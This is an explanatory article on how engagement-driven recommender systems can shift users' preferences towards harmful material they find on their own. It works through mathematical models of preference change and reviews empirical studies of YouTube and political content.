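# How recommender systems can cause harm by shifting preferences, even when they never recommend harmful content

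## How harm can follow when every recommendation is safe

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from far more than anyone could look through, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video, or the films on a streaming service's front page. Companies that run recommenders try to filter out material they class as harmful. A recommender can still contribute to harm without showing any of that material, because what people see affects what they come to want, and people also look for things on their own.

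Suppose a news feed never links to fabricated news. One of its readers follows health policy and likes to click on accurate but angry columns about officials who made serious mistakes, so the feed shows her more of them. Over some months, she comes to want mostly stories of official wrongdoing. One evening, when the feed has no new ones, she searches the web and finds a site that makes them up. This hypothetical example builds on one in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024). The paper illustrates its mathematical model with a social media platform that links to news sites but never to fake ones, which users can still reach by other means.

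### How a recommender picks what to show

Large platforms typically choose what to recommend in two steps. A fast, rough step cuts the whole stock of posts down to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model then scores each candidate by how likely this user is to engage with it. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes this prediction as the core of almost every social media feed, with adjustments on top, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen. The design is still in use at X, formerly Twitter, which published its feed's code in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities of engagement.

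The simplest way to use the scores is top-k recommendation, which shows the k highest-scoring candidates, where k is the number of places to fill. It is one example of a recommendation policy, a rule that picks items to show from those available. A common measure of a policy is its click-through rate, the probability that the user picks one of the recommended items.

The scores come from two lists of numbers, an item profile that describes the item and a user profile that describes the user's current tastes. The score is the inner product of the two, calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and it is high when the profiles align. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) illustrate this in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* with films placed on two scales, horror to romance and comedy to drama, where a user called Alice aligns strongly with *Titanic* and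 hardly at all with *Scary Movie*. Real profiles typically have 20 to 100 numbers, which an algorithm infers from what users have clicked, bought or watched, without anyone labelling them. The neural networks that now retrieve candidates on large platforms typically still end by computing an inner product.

Chee and colleagues use that alignment to predict behaviour. They give an item with profile v a score of exp(v · u) for a user with profile u, so every score is positive and each extra unit of the inner product v · u multiplies the score by about 2.7. They then apply the multinomial logit rule, a standard model of choice in econometrics, under which the chance of picking an option is proportional to its score. If the recommended items' scores sum to S, the user picks one of them with probability S / (S + c), where the constant c represents the appeal of everything else. Otherwise the user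 makes an organic choice, rejecting the recommendations and independently picking an item from the whole catalogue, on or off the platform, again with probability proportional to its score.

This example of the rule uses invented numbers. The first number in each profile represents practical detail, and the second represents distrust of officials. The reader of the news feed has the user profile (1, 1).

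| Item | Item profile | Inner product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to hospital waiting times | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.4 |
| Accurate, angry column about a health official | (0, 2) | 2 | 7.4 |
| Weather forecast | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated story of a cover-up (never shown) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2.7 |

A top-k feed with two places shows the guide and the column. Their scores add up to 14.8, so if c is 15, the click-through rate is 14.8 / 29.8, or about 50%. The other half of the time, she chooses for herself. The fabricated story has 2.7 of the catalogue's total score of 18.5, so she picks it in about 15% of her organic choices and reads it about 7% of the time overall.

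The rule assumes that a user who rejects the feed always picks something else, so it leaves out the possibility that she puts the phone down. A click-through rate of 50% is also far above what platforms achieve. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok as of 2023. Those figures do not translate directly into a value for c, however, because scrolling past a post is different from leaving the feed to search for something.

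### Why a perfect filter leaves a problem

Researchers and companies have worked hard to detect harmful items and remove them before anyone sees them. Chee and colleagues assume that this filtering works perfectly. In their model, the recommender never shows a harmful item, and a user can reach one only through an organic choice. No real filter is perfect, but the assumption isolates the harm that would remain if one were.

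If the reader's tastes did not change, such a feed could only help, since each time she clicks on a safe item she does not look elsewhere. Suppose, though, that she mostly clicks on the angry columns and that her user profile moves halfway towards theirs, to (0.5, 1.5). The guide's score falls to 2.7, while the column's rises to 20.1 and the fabricated story's to 12.2. The feed still shows the same two items, and its click-through rate rises to about 60%. She makes fewer organic choices than before, but about a third of them now fall on the fabricated story, so her overall chance of reading it almost doubles, from 7% to 13%.

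The feed's operator sees a better click-through rate and no rule violations. Common measures of harm would not reveal a problem either. For example, *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) supplies data for balancing a recommender's other goals against harm, which it measures by users' unwanted exposure to sensitive content. This measure is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't account for stories the feed never showed.

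A shift in tastes does not always raise the chance of harm. If the columns had been less like the fabricated story, the drift could have raised their score a lot and the story's only a little, and the extra clicks on the columns would have kept her away from the story. The risk comes from safe items whose profiles are close to those of harmful ones. A filter that checks items one at a time lets them through because each one is safe.

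### Three routes to harm

The reader in the example finds a harmful story on her own, after the feed has shifted her tastes towards it. She is more likely to search for it under one recommendation policy than under another. The model describes this causal effect, not who is to blame, so it can hold even if an adult who goes searching is responsible for what she reads and the feed neither hosted the story nor linked to it. The more serious doubts are factual ones about whether anyone can identify which items are harmful, and whether clicking on items changes tastes roughly as the example supposes.

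Harm can also build up from items that are harmless on their own, even if the user never leaves the platform. One post about dieting does most people no harm, but several hundred in a month might harm a teenager who already worries about her weight. An item's effect therefore depends on who sees it and what else that person has seen. *First, do no harm* (2026), a proposal for recommenders that might otherwise surround a user with material related to suicide, accounts for who sees an item by varying its penalty or reward with the user's vulnerability.

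Small effects can add up across a population. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises a study of this by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view but drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 46 times as much in total. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times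 as many as all the flagged stories together.

The estimate relies on stated intentions and a long extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how much a filter can miss if it removes only the most blatant items. It does not establish that repetition harms an individual, because the effects in the study add up over many readers. Whether the hundredth such headline still affects a person who has read the other ninety-nine remains an open question, and the answer matters for the limits on repetition that some platforms have adopted.

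Other researchers argue that a change in taste is itself harmful if the user would reject it, whatever she then consumes. Suppose the reader never searches for anything and reads only accurate columns for the rest of her life. She used to enjoy novels and gardening, and she would have been dismayed to learn that she would lose interest in both because columns got more clicks. Her dismay reflects a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a meta-preference for "bounded influence", meaning limits on how far and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences within a given period. Its example is a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, high-stimulation content. Chee and colleagues also cite work by Carroll and colleagues and by Ashton and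 Franklin, who argue that recommendations that shift preferences may amount to manipulation.

People's tastes change through age, friends and accident, so change alone can't be the problem. *Constructive Alignment* limits its concern to large or rapid shifts that the system mainly causes, "especially when they leave the person worse off". This leaves open whether a shift can be harmful without leaving the person worse off. If it can't, the harm is the loss of welfare, and the changed taste is only its cause. If it can, someone has to decide whether the person's earlier or later judgment counts, because she may be content afterward with a change she rejected beforehand.

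The usual tools are poorly suited to this kind of harm. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lists undesired changes in users' preferences among the negative effects of relying on recommenders, and identifies platform regulation and content moderation as the prevailing response. Moderators can remove a fabricated story, but they have no item to remove when a reader has lost her interest in novels.

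### Preference, behaviour, engagement and welfare

What people click on, what they want and what is good for them are different things that are easily confused. A preference is what a person would rather have, and the user profile is an estimate of it. Behaviour is everything she does, including searches the platform may never learn about. Engagement is the part of her behaviour that the platform can observe, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Welfare is how well off she is.

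Recommenders optimize for engagement largely because it is easy to measure. Narayanan uses "engagement" to mean any score defined only by the user's moment-to-moment actions, and points out that its great practical advantage is immediate feedback on every post in the feed. Companies also have a commercial reason to use it, because session length, engagement and return visits represent the attention they sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

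Engagement and welfare can diverge in familiar ways. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that she will later regret watching. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, which encouraged clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, which is a better measure but still a measure of engagement. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Dissatisfaction that develops more slowly is harder to detect. Someone who enjoys an app for six months and then decides that it has done her no lasting good may well quit, but the company will have made many changes by then and can rarely run an experiment long enough to learn which of them drove her away.

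A company that looks beyond engagement may still hesitate to accept less of it. Around the start of 2021, Facebook surveyed users on which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. This shows that Facebook was unwilling to let app visits fall, but it does not prove that the weaker version left users worse off, since the survey asked about posts and did not measure users' welfare.

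Mathematical models are limited in what they can establish because a user profile inferred from choices cannot distinguish between tastes, habits and beliefs. The reader may enjoy stories of cover-ups no more than she used to, but now think they are more likely to be true. The model of Chee and colleagues also has no term for welfare. It defines harm only by the label on the item, so a miserable reader who sticks to accurate columns counts as unharmed.

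Each route to harm therefore suggests its own definition of harm and its own remedy. If users are harmed by items they find on their own, designers can define harm as the probability that users choose such items, and select recommendations based on where tastes will settle. If harm builds up from innocuous items, designers can measure the gap between engagement and welfare, then rank by something closer to welfare or limit repetition and time spent. If the altered taste is itself the harm, designers need to specify a course of change that the user would accept, then penalise departures from it or remove the recommender's incentive to cause them. These remedies can conflict. A feed could make the reader less likely to seek out fabricated stories by giving her an appetite for celebrity gossip, but this would change her tastes just as much.

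## Models of how recommendations change preferences

The news feed example assumed that the reader's tastes moved halfway towards the angry columns. Researchers have proposed several rules for calculating such a shift from the user's current profile and what she has just seen or read. The rules differ on whether tastes eventually settle and on how people respond to items they dislike. These differences matter for predicting harm, because the same article can reduce the reader's distrust of officials under one rule and increase it under another.

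### Attraction

Under attraction, a user's profile moves towards whatever she consumes. Chee and colleagues write this as a weighted average. If a user with the profile u(t) consumes an item with the profile v, her next profile is

u(t+1) = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u(t)

Here u₀ is her inherent profile, the tastes she has before the recommender influences her. Subtracting u(t) from both sides gives the change in her profile at each step, α(v − u) + β(u₀ − u). The first term moves her a fraction α of the distance to the item, and the second moves her a fraction β of the distance back to her inherent tastes. Since she might choose any of several items, the paper tracks the average change across them, weighted by the probability that she chooses each.

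The paper's usual settings are α = 0.5 for safe items, α = 0.25 for harmful ones and β = 0.15. With these, a reader whose inherent profile is (1, 1) moves halfway towards a safe column with the profile (0, 2) after reading it once, to (0.5, 1.5), as in the earlier example. A second such column takes her to about (0.33, 1.68) and a third to (0.26, 1.74). Further columns bring her closer to (0.23, 1.77) but never past it, because the two pulls cancel out there. This limit is (αv + βu₀)/(α + β), a weighted average of the column's profile (77%) and her inherent one (23%). If she stopped reading, only the β term would apply, and her profile would move 15% of the remaining distance back to (1, 1) at each step.

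Attraction therefore predicts changes that are quick at first, limited in size and reversible. With a mixed feed, a user's choices depend on a profile that those choices also change, so it is harder to find where the profile settles.

### Preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reaches a less reassuring result for a recommender that keeps learning from the user's reactions. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) had already identified conditions under which a user's interests become extreme. Kalimeris and colleagues object that the earlier paper treated items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones.

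Their recommender shows one item at a time, chosen partly at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen. The score s is the inner product of the item profile and the recommender's estimate of the user profile. The recommender converts s into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 gives 50%. After the user reacts to an item, the recommender adjusts its estimate of her profile to fit her reaction.

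The user's actual probability of liking the item differs from the prediction by a drift term:

actual probability = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The user's sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1. The factor a(s) is the room left for change, equal to 1 − σ(s) for a positive score and σ(s) for a negative one. The drift function r(s) raises her liking for items with positive scores and lowers it for items with negative scores. It peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then declines, on the assumption that people with firm opinions rarely change them much.

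For a user with γ = 0.5 and an item with a score of 0.7, the recommender predicts that she will like the item 67% of the time. She actually likes it 83% of the time, so the recommender raises the score. Each increase also makes her more likely to like the item, so when the score reaches 1, the prediction is 73% but she likes the item 85% of the time.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, a profile of all zeros, if the items vary in every dimension of the profile. From any other starting point, the estimated profile gets longer at every step. If the item features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero.

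If users drift and the recommender keeps learning at a constant rate, the profile grows without limit. Lengthening at every step is not enough to prove this, because ever smaller increases can have a finite total. But if the profile stayed within some limit, scores would be limited too, so the drift could not fade below a certain strength. The profile would then lengthen by at least a fixed percentage at every step and eventually exceed the limit. Growth would level off only if users did not drift (γ = 0) or if the recommender's corrections shrank fast enough to have a finite total. Even unlimited growth soon becomes hard to notice. At a score of 3, the recommender predicts a 95% chance that the user will like the item, and the drift adds only about 0.002 percentage points.

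The paper's simulations used 100,000 artificial items, as well as profiles inferred from film ratings on MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo. The estimated profile grew in every case, and grew faster for more sensitive users. The chance of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1. With noisier updates, based on 30 reactions at a time, the profile still grew, but the recommendations narrowed much less consistently.

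To test mitigations, Kalimeris and colleagues made 1% of the artificial items problematic and gave users an initial leaning towards them. When they cut the share of problematic items to 0.1%, the recommender still became more likely over time to show one. Ordinary items that appealed to the user at the start acted as a "bridge" to the problematic ones. Slowing the recommender's adjustments worked better and kept the recommendations more varied. Two of the schedules they tried shrink the adjustments over time, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so in theory they only delay the growth.

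They also ran an experiment on a Facebook video recommender, with users for whom mildly sexual but permitted videos had averaged more than a quarter of what they saw over a week. For three weeks, the recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw progressively fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that heavy exposure to the videos had been putting some people off. The experiment did not test the drift function, because it measured what people saw and did, not whether their tastes had changed.

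Another weakness of the model is that the recommender's estimate directly affects what the user truly likes, as Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. Taken literally, a recommender could change the user's tastes by revising its estimate, without showing her anything. This makes the simulated success of slower learning less impressive, because tastes that depend on the estimate must change more slowly when the estimate does.

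*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models users whose tastes move towards what they are recommended. The recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trying items and observing the response. It treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. To study the learning and the changes in taste together, the paper replaces the random sequence of recommendations and reactions with equations for its average long-run course. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns what its users prefer. The outcome depends heavily on how it balances exploring (trying uncertain items) against exploiting (showing items that have done well). Recommenders that exploit more can polarise users' tastes.

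### Biased assimilation

Attraction draws a user towards everything she consumes, including an article she hates. Under biased assimilation, items she likes attract her and items she dislikes repel her. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, adapted the rule from theoretical work on opinion polarisation. They scale all profiles to length 1, so that only direction matters. When a user with the profile p sees an item with the profile q, her profile becomes

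p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

The inner product p · q is her affinity for the item, and η scales the step. Her preferences shift a lot when she strongly likes the item and do not change when she is indifferent to it.

If the recommender keeps showing the user the same item, she ends up either fully aligned with it or fully opposed to it, depending on the sign of her initial affinity for it. Each step multiplies the part of her profile that lies along the item by 1 + η and then rescales the profile, so the ratio of the rest of her profile to that part shrinks by a factor of 1 + η. The paper's formula for this result has an exponent of −t, but its proof correctly derives −2t. Dean and Morgenstern also consider users who become less sensitive over time. These users change more slowly but still end up fully aligned or fully opposed.

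The table shows how the reader's profile changes under both rules. Her profile, scaled to length 1, starts at (0.71, 0.71), where the second number again represents distrust of officials. In one case, she repeatedly reads an angry column with the profile (0, 1). In the other, she repeatedly reads an article defending officials with the profile (0, −1). The weights for attraction are the same as before, and η is 0.5.

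| Articles read | Column: attraction | Column: biased assimilation | Defence: attraction | Defence: biased assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.85) | (0.55, 0.83) | (0.35, −0.15) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| 2 | (0.23, 0.90) | (0.41, 0.91) | (0.23, −0.45) | (0.41, 0.91) |
| 3 | (0.19, 0.92) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.19, −0.55) | (0.28, 0.96) |
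| Eventually | (0.16, 0.93) | (0, 1) | (0.16, −0.61) | (0, 1) |

For the column, the rules give similar results over the first few steps. They differ mainly in the long run, when attraction leaves her with some of her interest in practical detail and biased assimilation removes it completely. A platform with a few weeks of data on people reading things they like would struggle to tell the rules apart.

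The two models disagree about the effect of even one article defending officials. Under attraction, the article makes her more trusting, while under biased assimilation it increases her distrust exactly as much as the column does, because reversing the direction of q changes the sign of both p · q and q, and the two changes cancel out. A designer who believed in attraction might add such articles to the feed to protect her from fabricated stories, but under biased assimilation they would make her more receptive to those stories.

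The table is based on the assumption that she reads whatever the feed shows her, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. In Chee and colleagues' model, only the items she chooses affect her. With her initial profile, she would choose the column about four times as often as the defence if the feed offered both, so under attraction, adding the defence would do less good than the table suggests.

A user may also read a recommended item without changing her mind. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) model influence with a Gaussian function (a bell-shaped curve) to reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. When every user gets the same recommendations, their model can settle into either of two stable states. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) instead models confirmation bias in the feedback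 users give. A more biased user is more likely to react positively to items that match her tastes, which affects what the recommender learns about her.

Biased assimilation makes it easy for a recommender to please a user. It only has to find one item she likes a little and keep showing it to her, and she will come to love it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore go on to study how a recommender could leave preferences roughly where they started.

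### Aversion and social influence

None of these rules allows for the user simply to get bored. Lu, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Recommendations Under Attraction, Aversion, and Social Influence*, include both boredom and the effect of friends. In their model, the user adopts a friend's previous profile with probability s at each step. Otherwise, she follows her inherent tastes with probability a, moves to the weighted average m of past recommendations with probability g, or moves to its opposite, −m, with probability d. Averaged over these possibilities, her profile is

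(1 − s)[a · u₀ + (g − d)m] + s × the average profile of her friends

The influence of past recommendations depends on the difference between g and d. If they are equal, the feed has no direct effect on her average tastes. If d is larger, a long run of angry columns turns her away from them. Repetition causes the aversion in this model, so even someone who loved the first ten columns can develop it.

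Social influence spreads the effect to people who never saw the recommendations. Suppose the reader has a friend who copies her 30% of the time and whose own feed contains no columns. The friend's average profile eventually shifts 30% as much as the reader's. A platform that evaluates its recommendations one user at a time would miss the friend's shift.

Lu and colleagues also fitted part of their model to timestamped film ratings from 4,600 users of Flixster, 443 of FilmTipSet and 8,900 of MovieLens, divided into periods of one to three months. Between 14.0% and 19.6% of users showed strong attraction or aversion, depending on the site. On MovieLens, 9.0% were strongly attracted and 7.0% strongly averse. The model predicted held-out ratings better than standard matrix factorisation, which infers profiles from ratings but keeps them fixed. Its error was about 12% lower on Flixster and FilmTipSet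 and 6% lower on MovieLens.

This is evidence that tastes change, but weaker evidence that recommendations change them. The data record the films people rated, not the films a recommender showed them, so someone whose interest in horror was growing anyway could be mistaken for someone drawn to the genre by seeing horror films. Some of the improvement may also come from letting profiles change at all, whatever the cause. In a test on artificial data, the method estimated the weight on inherent tastes well, but its typical errors for attraction and aversion were 0.58 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fit depends only on the difference between attraction and aversion, so it cannot distinguish a user who feels both equally strongly from one who feels neither. Lu and colleagues did not fit the social part of the model to the ratings.

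### Psychological evidence for the rules

Curmei and colleagues argue that update rules should start from effects that psychologists have observed in experiments. They write three such effects as formulas:

| Effect | What happens | Change in the profile u |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | People come to like what they see often | γ(v − u) |
| Hedonic adaptation | Feelings return to a baseline after a change | γ(b − u), where b is the baseline profile |
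| Operant conditioning | People turn towards what is better than expected and away from what is worse | γ × size of surprise × (±v − u) |

In the last formula, the sign is positive for a pleasant surprise and negative for a disappointment. Adding the first two formulas, with different strengths and u₀ as the baseline, gives the attraction rule of Chee and colleagues. Curmei and colleagues prove that any combination of the three formulas keeps preferences within limits if the strengths add to no more than 1. They consider it implausible that interest in one type of content can grow without limit, and they count this prediction against models that make it.

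The evidence for mere exposure is extensive. The paper cites a review of 200 studies, but many of these used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to films or news. In an experiment closer to advertising, people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

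In the experiments on hedonic adaptation, enjoyment faded. On a 100-point scale, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Happiness with paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and with a sticker by 4.5 points in three days. These results suggest that people tire of an item, which fits aversion at least as well as a return to inherent tastes. They also conflict with the experiments on mere exposure, in which repetition made people like things more. The hedonic adaptation experiments lasted from seconds to days, whereas a feed can repeat a theme for years.

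Research on opinions may offer better support for the idea that people keep being pulled back towards their inherent tastes. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people influence one another but remain attached to their initial views. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) says this model has extensive empirical support. Applying it to recommendations assumes that people respond to a feed much as they respond to one another.

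The evidence for operant conditioning is harder to apply to preferences, because it concerns behaviour and much of it comes from animals. When Curmei and colleagues simulated users whose preferences followed operant conditioning, the users swung between enthusiasm and boredom. A user's liking for a repeated item rose until her expectations caught up, and then a small disappointment made her liking collapse. The researchers found no psychological evidence of such cycles.

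Another of their simulations shows how misleading a platform's metrics can be if the mere-exposure model is right. They designed a recommender to keep changing a user's tastes by showing her only items that lay in the direction in which her tastes had just moved. Changing her tastes let it achieve both higher engagement and more varied consumption than the standard method, which is the best possible compromise between the two when tastes are fixed.

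Curmei and colleagues did not test their formulas on platform data. Kalimeris and colleagues tried several values of user sensitivity, from 0.2 to 0.8, but did not estimate it from behaviour. Chee and colleagues inferred item profiles and inherent profiles from MovieLens ratings, but set the weights α and β by hand. Their weights give harmful items half the pull of safe ones, which limits how far one fabricated story can draw the reader in the model towards the next.

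## What studies of real users show

Chee and colleagues' model assumes that recommendations change what people want, and that this change leads them to harmful material the recommender never showed them. Experiments on whether recommendations change preferences have had mixed results. Testing whether changed preferences lead to harm is much harder, because researchers would need to know what people do after they leave the platform.

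Most of the research concerns politics on YouTube and X, so it matches the models only loosely. Researchers usually count a video as harmful if it comes from a channel they class as extremist, and they usually measure preferences by asking survey questions about policy. These questions measure opinions, such as a person's view of the minimum wage, rather than how much she wants to watch videos about it.

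### Automated accounts and browsing logs

Early studies mostly examined what YouTube recommends. *Systematic review*, a 2022 overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, covered seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender in leading people towards it. One of the six found that a viewer could get from anti-extremist videos to extremist ones in two clicks.

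Many researchers have used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that watch videos by a fixed rule and record what the site suggests next. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and scored the slant of each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As the accounts followed successive recommendations, the average slant moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing ones. The recommendations matched each account's politics from the start but hardly escalated. A more recent audit of YouTube's short videos, described in Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025), found a drift away from politics and towards entertainment. Sock puppets have no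 preferences, so neither audit can show whether recommendations change what real users prefer.

Records of what people watch give less reason to blame recommendations. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers with 2020 browsing data from 1,181 people recruited from a representative US sample. A small group who already scored high on gender and racial resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist and "alternative" channels (a milder category that may serve as a gateway to fringe ideas). These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. According to Nyhan, an earlier report on 915 participants, tracked by browser extension from April to October 2020, found that more than 9% had watched at least one video from an extremist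 channel and 22% had watched at least one from an alternative channel. He does not think the results clear YouTube. In Newswise's *subscriptions fuel extreme youtube video views*, he describes it as hosting such videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined viewing logs with bots. Each bot first replayed a real person's viewing history so YouTube would treat it as that person. Some bots then kept copying the person's later choices, while others chose from the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the top video in the sidebar. The bots that followed a rule ended up watching videos that were more moderate than those the real person had watched. When heavy viewers of partisan videos switched to moderate ones, the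 sidebar stopped reflecting their old tastes within about 30 videos, although the homepage adjusted more slowly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

The comparison isolates what the recommender does next, given the history a person has already built up, so it cannot show how earlier recommendations contributed to that history. The sidebar soon stops reflecting what a person used to watch, but this is little evidence that the person's tastes change as quickly. Someone who has acquired a taste for partisan videos may keep it long after the recommendations change.

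### The amplification paradox

Audits suggested that YouTube's algorithm favours extreme videos, while studies of user logs suggested that it is not the main reason people watch them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation for both findings that does not require preferences to change.

One simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The recommender showed each user 20 items at a time, favouring those that the ten most similar users had consumed. The far-left and far-right topics had 75 items each and appealed strongly to only a few users.

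In the first simulation, users picked at random from whatever the recommender showed them, much as a sock puppet does. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13%, close to its share of the catalogue, to about 17% after 20 steps. In the second, users were likelier to pick items they valued more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared these choices with what the same users would pick from the whole catalogue if there were no recommender. For each topic, this benchmark is

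value to the user of all items on the topic / value to the user of all items in the catalogue

Users never chose far-left or far-right items more often than the benchmark, whatever topic they started from. The recommender therefore reduced consumption of extreme items, even though it had steered random clickers towards them. Most users ignored such items, and the few who wanted more than the recommender offered would have had to find them elsewhere, which could explain the subscriptions and external links in the logs.

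The benchmark is the same as an organic choice in Chee and colleagues' model, except that their model gives each item an exponential score. The simulation therefore supports one part of Chee and colleagues' account, that people go elsewhere for what a feed does not supply. It does not test whether feeds create the demand, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues hold every user's tastes fixed. They also tried only one set of parameters, and present the model as a possible explanation of the conflicting findings rather than a realistic picture of YouTube.

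### Why a log cannot show where a taste came from

Suppose a log shows the news feed's reader clicking on more and more angry columns over three months and then searching for the site with the fabricated stories. The feed may have shifted her profile from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). Or her profile may have been (0.5, 1.5) all along, perhaps because of a bad experience in hospital, and the feed's recommendations took three months to match it. Both explanations fit the same log. A recommender bases what it shows on what people like, so what they see will correlate with what they later look for even if it has no influence on them.

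Data on the reader's choices outside the feed could help, if it went back far enough. The fabricated story's share of those choices would have risen over the three months if the feed had shifted her tastes, but would have been high from the first week if the feed had only discovered them. But a platform's log doesn't include those choices, and it usually starts after the platform has had some influence. Even a clear rise would not prove that the feed was responsible, because a friend or a political scandal could have had the same effect.

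This also limits what the YouTube logs can show. Chen and colleagues measured resentment before the viewing they recorded, but many participants had probably used YouTube for years by then. Subscriptions look like a sign of an existing taste, but they too may result from a recommendation made long ago. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that the findings of Chen and colleagues leave open whether recommendations first introduced these viewers to the channels.

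How people reach extremist channels doesn't settle the question either. If most views come from subscriptions and external links, that is evidence against a "rabbit hole", in which the recommender itself serves ever more extreme videos, but not against harm through shifted preferences. In Chee and colleagues' model, that harm occurs even though all views of harmful content come from outside the recommendations.

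### Experiments on a copy of YouTube

When studies randomly assign people to receive different recommendations, the groups start with similar tastes on average, so a reliable difference between them afterwards must come from the recommendations.

Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week after an initial survey, each participant watched a first video and then up to four more, choosing each additional video from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted condition, compared with two in the balanced condition. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered the survey again immediately afterwards. The researchers combined the survey answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

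The recommendations changed what people watched. With slanted recommendations, the liberal share of the videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. The recommendations sometimes affected viewing time too. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

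The slanted recommendations barely changed policy attitudes. After correction for the number of tests, only two effects on attitudes were statistically significant, both in the same study of the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative on the index, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 points more conservative. The studies were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 would mean that 16% of participants had moved one step on every five-point question.

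A fourth study tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Escalation had no detectable effect. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but escalation did not change how much they reported learning.

The four studies recruited 8,883 people, although the first three kept only 6,044 of their 7,851 recruits in the final analysis. The estimates were precise enough to make the null results informative, but the two conditions differed only slightly. A difference of 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video per person, which would probably not change many people's views on gun control.

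Liu and colleagues reply that short exposure can persuade. In comparable experiments published in the same journal over a decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some of these experiments found strong effects. In their own experiments, moderates who were given slanted recommendations after a conservative first video ended up slightly more conservative than those who were given them after a liberal one. This shows that the survey could detect persuasion, but starting people on opposite sides is a stronger treatment than changing one recommendation in four.

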